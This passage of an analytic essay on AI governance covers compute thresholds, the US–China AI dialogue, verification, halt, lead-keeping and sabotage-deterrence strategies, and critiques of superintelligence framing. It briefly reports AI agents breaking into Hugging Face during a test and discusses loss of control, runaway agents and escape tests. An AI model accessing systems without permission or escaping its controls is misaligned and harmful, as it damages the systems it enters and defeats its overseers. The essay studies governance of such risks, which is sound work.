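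The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 determines who has duties, but it doesn't cap the compute anyone may use. At the lower rate in the worked example, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years to keep covering models of the same capability, and the Act lets the Commission change it as algorithms improve. The Act has larger gaps elsewhere. It excludes military and national security uses, and its duties may not apply at all to a model that a company keeps purely for its own research.

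| Arrangement | What it binds | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The signatories' internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Outside evaluators at the company | Mainly loss of reputation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
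| US–China dialogue | No agreed limit on AI development | Nobody | There is no limit to breach |

The American and European arrangements all concern companies, while the dialogue between the United States and China is the only one of the four between rival states. It is also the least demanding. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first round in September, within their existing trade talks. Afterwards they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to do so again by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

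UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the second round. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in September, had said beforehand in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Gilad Abiri similarly suggested in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a natural next step, since two countries that test for the same things can at least compare results.

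Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

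An agreement to have humans make certain military decisions would be very hard to verify. A foreign observer can see an air strike but not who approved it, or whether that person considered the decision carefully or just accepted a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. A clear definition would help armies train their own officers, even if rivals couldn't check whether they followed it.

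The incident channel is more practical, but in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Both governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

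These thresholds would give quite different results. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met Triolo's threshold, but not Chan's, if the company's servers had been in China. A government can pass on only what it knows, so even a perfectly honest US government could not have sent a warning in July until OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he still sees the talks as a way to build confidence. That seems fair. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either side to give anything up, so neither gets practice in checking whether the other has.

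### How far research can help

Dafoe claims that advances in verification could help rivals coordinate, which is easiest to defend for devices that monitor chips. If a device can confirm that a training run stayed below the compute cap without revealing anything else, states can accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. An agreed test of whether a system can be controlled would help even more. Parties could then limit dangerous systems directly instead of using compute as a proxy for danger, and a developer with a safe system wouldn't have to stop just because the system was large.

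Some technical research makes an agreement harder to check. Every improvement in training efficiency lowers the cap on training compute needed to hold capability constant, which makes violations smaller and easier to hide. Some of these improvements will come from safety researchers, who also want to get more from limited compute.

One could object that the obstacle is political, because Washington and Beijing haven't agreed on any limit for a device to check. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The understanding on military AI shows that governments will make a promise they can't verify when it is vague. But they might make one that requires real concessions only if they could check it, and better verification methods would remove at least one reason for refusing.

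The history of nuclear weapons suggests that technical experts can make a good plan for international control possible but can't make anyone adopt it. In his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe recalls the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which he considers the most serious plan for international control of atomic energy. He thinks it wouldn't have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe predicts that any detailed plan for AI written many years ahead will fail too. He still favours planning, because it trains people whom governments can call on when an opportunity comes.

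### Secrets, incumbents and cheats

Inspection can expose secrets, since a visitor who checks a training run might learn the algorithm that made it efficient, and a list of data centres could be used to choose targets. The usual solution is to design checks that answer one narrow question and reveal nothing else. This is good in principle, but it depends on devices that engineers are still developing, and each side has to believe that the other hasn't hidden a spying tool inside. Baker and colleagues themselves want guardrails against abuse. The two sides could build the devices together and let either take random samples apart, which would be slow but wouldn't require them to trust each other.

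Even talks reveal information about the participants. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials support the talks partly because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Beijing can read it too. Triolo expects the incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information, and the same is probably true of any more ambitious arrangement.

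Another objection is that rules protect incumbents. A $5 million audit takes 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on AI, but 25% of the budget of one that spends $20 million. One response is to exempt small developers with a compute threshold. This is convincing at 10^26 operations, which affects only projects with tens of thousands of chips, but much less so at 2.8 × 10^24, where a start-up with 800 chips might need an inspector. Governments could also pay for small firms' inspections or exempt models with low measured capabilities. Unlike an audit, a cap holds back the leaders most, since followers can keep improving until they reach it. This may be why leading companies often prefer rules about procedures.

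The oldest objection is that states will cheat. Some probably will, and the smuggled chips show that people are willing to help them. But China never accepted the American export controls, so the smuggling is weak evidence about whether it would break an agreement it had signed and benefited from. An agreement can also survive some cheating, as long as no state can cheat on a scale that would change who is ahead before the others notice. At the start of the worked example, cheating on that scale takes a site with 29,000 chips and as much electricity as a small town uses, which a rival has a reasonable chance of finding. Two years later it may take 800 chips, and the parties will need either much better ways to detect cheating or a limit on something other than compute.

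## Which problem to put first

Better ways of detecting secret training runs will take years to develop, so governments would have to start on them before knowing whether they want an agreement. Whether this work should come before work on control depends largely on beliefs about how hard it is to control a very capable AI system and how likely rivals are to coordinate. The table sorts the main strategies by these beliefs.

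| | Rivals can probably coordinate | Rivals probably can't coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Control is very hard | An international halt | Sabotage, or the threat of it, to keep every project slow |
| Control is achievable with enough time | A joint project, or shared limits on speed | One country or coalition keeps a lead and spends it on safety |

The sorting is rough. Amodei's call for pacing belongs at the bottom left, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. A state might sabotage a rival's project because it expects the rival to control its AI system and use it for conquest.

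The two beliefs also interact. Suppose a government with a long lead has an 80% chance of avoiding a loss of control. If it seeks a halt and the halt fails, it loses part of its lead, and the chance drops to 60%. If a halt that holds is completely safe, and only this risk matters, the government should seek a halt that has more than a 50% chance of holding. Now suppose control is much harder, so that the government's chance is 30% with its full lead and 20% after a failed halt. A halt is then worth seeking if it has more than a 12.5% chance of holding. Someone who is pessimistic enough about control can therefore favour an agreement that will probably fail.

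### A halt, and the means to call one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began with technical research on AI and started to shift towards policy and public communication in 2023. Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda gives the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which are not necessarily those of the whole institute. Barnett and Scher work on governance because they are pessimistic about control. They expect that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, people will lose control of it and probably die out, and they think alignment may take decades of research.

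They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
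| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little state interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | States keep each other's projects slow by threatening to wreck them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher don't expect the Light-Touch scenario to last, because they think governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They also accept that there isn't enough political support for a halt today, so they mainly ask states to preserve the option to halt later. They argue that people who doubt AI will escape control might still want that option, since the same monitoring would help against terrorists. An authoritarian government could also use this system, but they think careful design and shared enforcement can reduce that danger.

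The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt that a halt would last. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they criticise attempts to prevent misuse by denying most people access to capable models. Enriched uranium gave nuclear controls a physical bottleneck, but the core techniques of AI are widely known. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on them instead of strengthening its defences.

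This objection also applies to a halt that depends on counting chips. Barnett and Scher could reply that better defences against criminals won't stop a superintelligence, and that governments can pay for both. That reply addresses the complaint about neglected defences, but not the one about cheaper training. In the worked example of a falling compute cap, a forbidden project could shrink from 29,000 chips to 800 in two years, and Barnett and Scher's halt might have to last for decades. States would probably have to restrict research on algorithms as well, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

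### Keeping one side ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Barnett and Scher draw on his account and Amodei's to describe a US National Project. They oppose the plan and say they may have misrepresented its supporters. In their version, the government protects AI companies' secrets, restricts exports and then takes a central role in development. The project uses AI to speed up AI research until it has a superintelligence. If the system does what its developers intend, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and can shut down competing projects.

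A secure lead would give the project time to finish its controls, but seven things have to go well for the plan to work. The project has to stay ahead, keep its systems from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits of hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If each had a 90% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance of all seven going well would be only 48%. At 80% each, it would be 21%.

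This calculation is a weaker objection to the plan than it looks. The obstacles aren't independent, since good security helps with several of them at once. A halt also faces obstacles, including persuading rival states to join, finding hidden chips and keeping the agreement in force through changes of government. A stronger objection is that the plan makes some of its own obstacles worse, because a state that fears permanent defeat has more reason to hurry, steal or attack.

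*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of the lead-keeping view. It argues that because AI is unlike earlier technologies, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. The argument is reasonable for defensive tools, but a general-purpose model that finds software flaws for defenders can often find them for attackers too, so a rival may see a defensive build-up as racing.

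Supporters of racing often treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes its premises. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how much the opponent's response matters. Racing alone brings 4, mutual care 3, mutual racing 1, and taking care alone 0. Suppose the opponent has a 90% chance of racing if it sees us race. Racing is then worth 1.3 on average, and taking care is worth more if it lowers that chance below about 57%. If the opponent would race 80% of the time even against a careful rival, taking care is worth only 0.6. The dispute is therefore partly about how Beijing and Washington react to each other, and neither side of it has a good way to measure that.

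Another argument for consolidation doesn't depend on which country wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This supports merging projects within a country, but two merged national projects could still race each other. It supports an international project at least as well. In either case, a longer lead brings more concentrated power.

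### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different answer to mistrust in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. This doesn't require anyone to solve the control problem first or to trust other states' promises. If the threat is credible enough, rivals may never have to carry it out.

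Barnett and Scher identify the main weakness, which is that rivals have to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. If spies need four months to notice the project and saboteurs need another two to act, they can stop a project that takes a year, but not one that succeeds in five months because AI has sped up the research. The threat may therefore work best while AI advances slowly and fail when AI advances quickly, which is when it matters most.

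Nuclear deterrence has survived for decades despite false alarms, which is some reason to think this arrangement could too. But a nuclear state threatens to respond to an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. Here the trigger is progress in a laboratory, and a government that has to guess how far a rival has got might strike too early. The rival could rebuild its data centres, but it might retaliate against something other than a data centre.

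States could reduce these errors by agreeing on what counts as dangerous and letting each other monitor them. The strategy appeals to people who are skeptical of coordination, but Barnett and Scher think that making the threat reliable may take so much coordination that the strategy ends up resembling their Off Switch.

### When the contest itself is the danger

The computer scientist Robin Young sees even a well-designed threat of sabotage as a symptom of the main problem. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares AI developers to passengers who fight over a steering wheel and crash before reaching any destination. States might cut precautions, or they might attack because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to succeed. Disaster could then come before anyone had built AGI, and alignment research would have been irrelevant.

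Young compares AI development to nuclear weapons research, which Young says caused near-catastrophic conflicts long before anyone deployed a bomb. That history is doubtful, since the best-known near miss, the Cuban missile crisis, happened when both superpowers already had nuclear arsenals. Young doesn't estimate how likely a war over unfinished AI is, so the claim that competition is the more immediate danger remains a plausible conjecture.

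As a remedy, Young proposes a consortium whose members share their models' weights. In one example, core members would need at least 20% of the leading laboratories' computing capacity and 80% of the best benchmark performance. They would register encrypted plans for each major training run in advance, so that others could check compliance without learning trade secrets. A member would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours of a confirmed breach of the rules.

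The first version of the paper includes a theorem on when such cooperation is stable. A developer that cooperates gains μβ from shared knowledge, while one that defects gains λα from its own capability but suffers a punishment ξ. One condition requires ξ to be at least λα/δ, where δ is the weight given to the future and is below 1. Another requires μβ to be greater than ξ plus a non-negative term. If λα is 2 and δ is 0.8, for example, ξ has to be at least 2.5, so μβ has to be more than 2.5. The conditions can therefore hold only if developers would gain more from cooperating than from defecting even without punishment, which leaves little dilemma to solve.

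The proof also borrows a result for games in which everyone sees every defection, but in the model, audits catch a defecting developer only 80% of the time. The consortium could still be a good idea, but its success depends on whether shared knowledge is worth more than a private lead. That is most doubtful near the end of a race, when losing access to the pool may no longer matter. Shared weights would also be only as secure as the least careful member keeps them, so Barnett and Scher would probably think the consortium spreads the danger.

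An introduction to AI governance published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reaches a similar priority without assuming that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. It assumes only that people will learn to build powerful AI some time before they learn to build it safely, and that a single organisation could cause a catastrophe in between. In a footnote, it suggests that constraining competition is "arguably nearly sufficient" for safety, because developers who want to survive would then invest enough in precautions.

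If MIRI's team is right that the research could take decades, even a developer with no competitors might run out of patience. BlueDot Impact's own list of dangers also includes misjudgment. A developer under no pressure can believe that an unsafe system is safe, and wanting to survive won't help it if the tests are misleading.

### Doubting superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, shared by everyone discussed so far, that AI may become powerful enough for one failure, or one winner, to decide the future. Their 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how people adopt it. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, except in a few tasks where speed or calculation is decisive.

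Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will acquire power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from acquiring power. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering. A system gets access only to what its task requires, monitors look for unusual behaviour, circuit breakers stop it at a set limit, and people can reverse its actions.

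The essay applies the same approach to competition. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers all neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost, which had fallen on others. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. Social media turned out worse, partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. A country that uses AI carelessly will mostly have the accidents at home, so rival states have little reason to compete by neglecting safety. The essay compares AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons.

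This comparison works partly because the essay leaves out military AI. Young and Hendrycks see military uses as much of the reason states would race. The argument also concerns the use of AI more than its development, so it applies less to a contest to build the most capable model.

The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up early and lead to a redesign. The July agents did their damage during a test, before this gradual adoption could protect people. Yet the controls that failed were mostly ordinary, such as network isolation and quick responses to alerts, and better ones might have prevented the attack.

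*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail later. It draws a comparison with espionage. Good passwords may keep out an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to know whether its own staff are loyal. Similarly, people dealing with a system much more capable than they are would need to know what it was trying to do.

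Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how to treat uncertainty. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because its true probability might be zero and research might show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where no amount of research would remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that experts disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. Early in 2020, similar doubts about unproven assumptions led some people to play down the coronavirus.

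The reply is a convincing reason to prepare for the risk, but it doesn't settle how much to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor are strongest on policy, where they explain why a compromise won't work. Concentrating advanced AI in a few well-guarded places might help contain a superintelligence, but it would strengthen monopolies and leave everyone dependent on them. Spreading the technology helps society defend itself against ordinary misuse, but it could release a system that nobody can control. Some measures, such as greater transparency, help in either case.

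Resilience, the strategy Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, also poses a coordination problem, because schools, hospitals, power companies and several government agencies would all have to improve their defences. In their 2026 essay, they concede that the US government is not known for managing this kind of work well.

Another line of criticism goes further, treating the idea of AGI itself as the obstacle. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, in its subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If that is right, both the control problem and the race to AGI lead policymakers to regulate something that will never exist. But some concerns in each framing would remain, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not AGI and the companies that make such agents do compete.

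### Who gets to define the risk

Scientists and officials from rival countries repeatedly agree at conferences that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they continue to compete. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that their warnings don't produce cooperation because defining the risk has become part of the competition.

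On this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthiness, where it can use its experience of regulation. China calls AI safety a global public good, which supports its case against Western dominance. Companies do the same when they favour the safety tests on which their own models do well. The American use of the term "super intelligence" after the September 2026 talks with China is a small example of this pattern.

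Dong concludes that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should try different models of governance, learn from each other and keep each other in check. This approach suits problems such as bias or unemployment, where one country's mistake mostly affects its own people and others can learn from it. It works much less well for loss of control, where one careless project could endanger everyone, including people in countries with better governance.

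Dong accepts that solid technical research and practical safeguards are needed however people define the risk. A warning can also be true even if a country benefits from it. For example, the result of a test of whether agents can escape their restrictions doesn't depend on who benefits from that result.

### Facts, values and words

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examine a related dispute between people who work on the present social harms of AI and people who work on alignment. They think it stems partly from a factual disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many disputes about urgency, regulation and money follow from that disagreement. The strategies in this section raise other factual questions, such as how a rival reacts to restraint and how quickly spies would notice a secret project.

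Better evidence could narrow these gaps, but it wouldn't remove differences in values. Suppose a government can either reduce by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, or save the lives of 5,000 members of a badly treated minority. If it counts every expected death equally, reducing the chance of disaster is better, because it saves 8,000 lives on average. If it gives double weight to those who are already worst off, the 5,000 count as 10,000, and saving them is better. Including future generations would again favor reducing the chance of disaster. Bristow and colleagues associate the alignment community with the first way of counting and the study of present harms with the second, but warn that real people don't divide neatly into two camps.

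Some apparent disagreements arise because writers use "control" to mean different things. When Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control, they mean that organisations can limit and supervise the AI they use. MIRI is pessimistic about whether anyone can give a superintelligence the aims its designers intend. Both could be right, as long as no one builds a superintelligence. A writer who wants the West to keep "control" of AI is talking about which countries decide how it develops.

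"Governance" can also mean several things, such as a treaty between great powers, a safety inspector for one industry, or the whole contest over how to describe the risk. Distrust between Washington and Beijing might be a reason to think a treaty is hopeless, but it is no reason to doubt that a transport regulator can revoke a licence.

### Money, expertise and responsibility

The choice of framing may also affect who gets funding. Researchers who study present harms complain that money and talented students go to speculative dangers instead. Bristow and colleagues say that some people on the other side deny the imbalance, but their paper doesn't offer figures that would settle the question. It is also unclear how much the two kinds of research compete for the same money. A donor who pays for research on human extinction might not otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software.

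Critics make a broader claim about investment in AI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that inflated promises have drawn unprecedented investment and political attention to AGI, although nobody has defined it clearly. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly holds that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing many policy debates. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on statements by leaders in the field. These show how the leaders describe AGI, but not how much money they would have raised without promising it, since some investors may have been attracted by the companies' sales.

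Each framing also favours certain experts. If the main problem is control, governments will turn to machine-learning researchers, many of whom work for AI companies. If it is coordination, they need people who understand treaties, intelligence and economic incentives. Neither group is likely to include many people who have lost a job or been denied a loan because of an algorithm. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the alignment community comes from a narrow range of social and educational backgrounds and dismisses expertise on present harms.

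Expert surveys don't settle the question either. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. A researcher could choose that answer whether they think AGI is a fantasy or think it would kill everyone.

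Which problem is put first also affects who is held responsible. In the dispute that Bristow and colleagues describe, people concerned with present harms tend to hold developers responsible for what they build, while the alignment side puts more weight on economic and geopolitical forces beyond any developer's control. Those forces are real, but a company can use them as an excuse, since every competitor can say that someone else would have built it.

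Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the opposite mistake. A ban on releasing a model restricts a company that has harmed no one in order to stop a criminal who might. They want a higher standard of justification for such rules, especially when the harm is only predicted and officials bypass the normal democratic process. Their argument is persuasive when criminals could get a similar tool a few months later. It is less persuasive when the danger comes from the company's own system, as it did at OpenAI in July, because the restricted company also created the risk.
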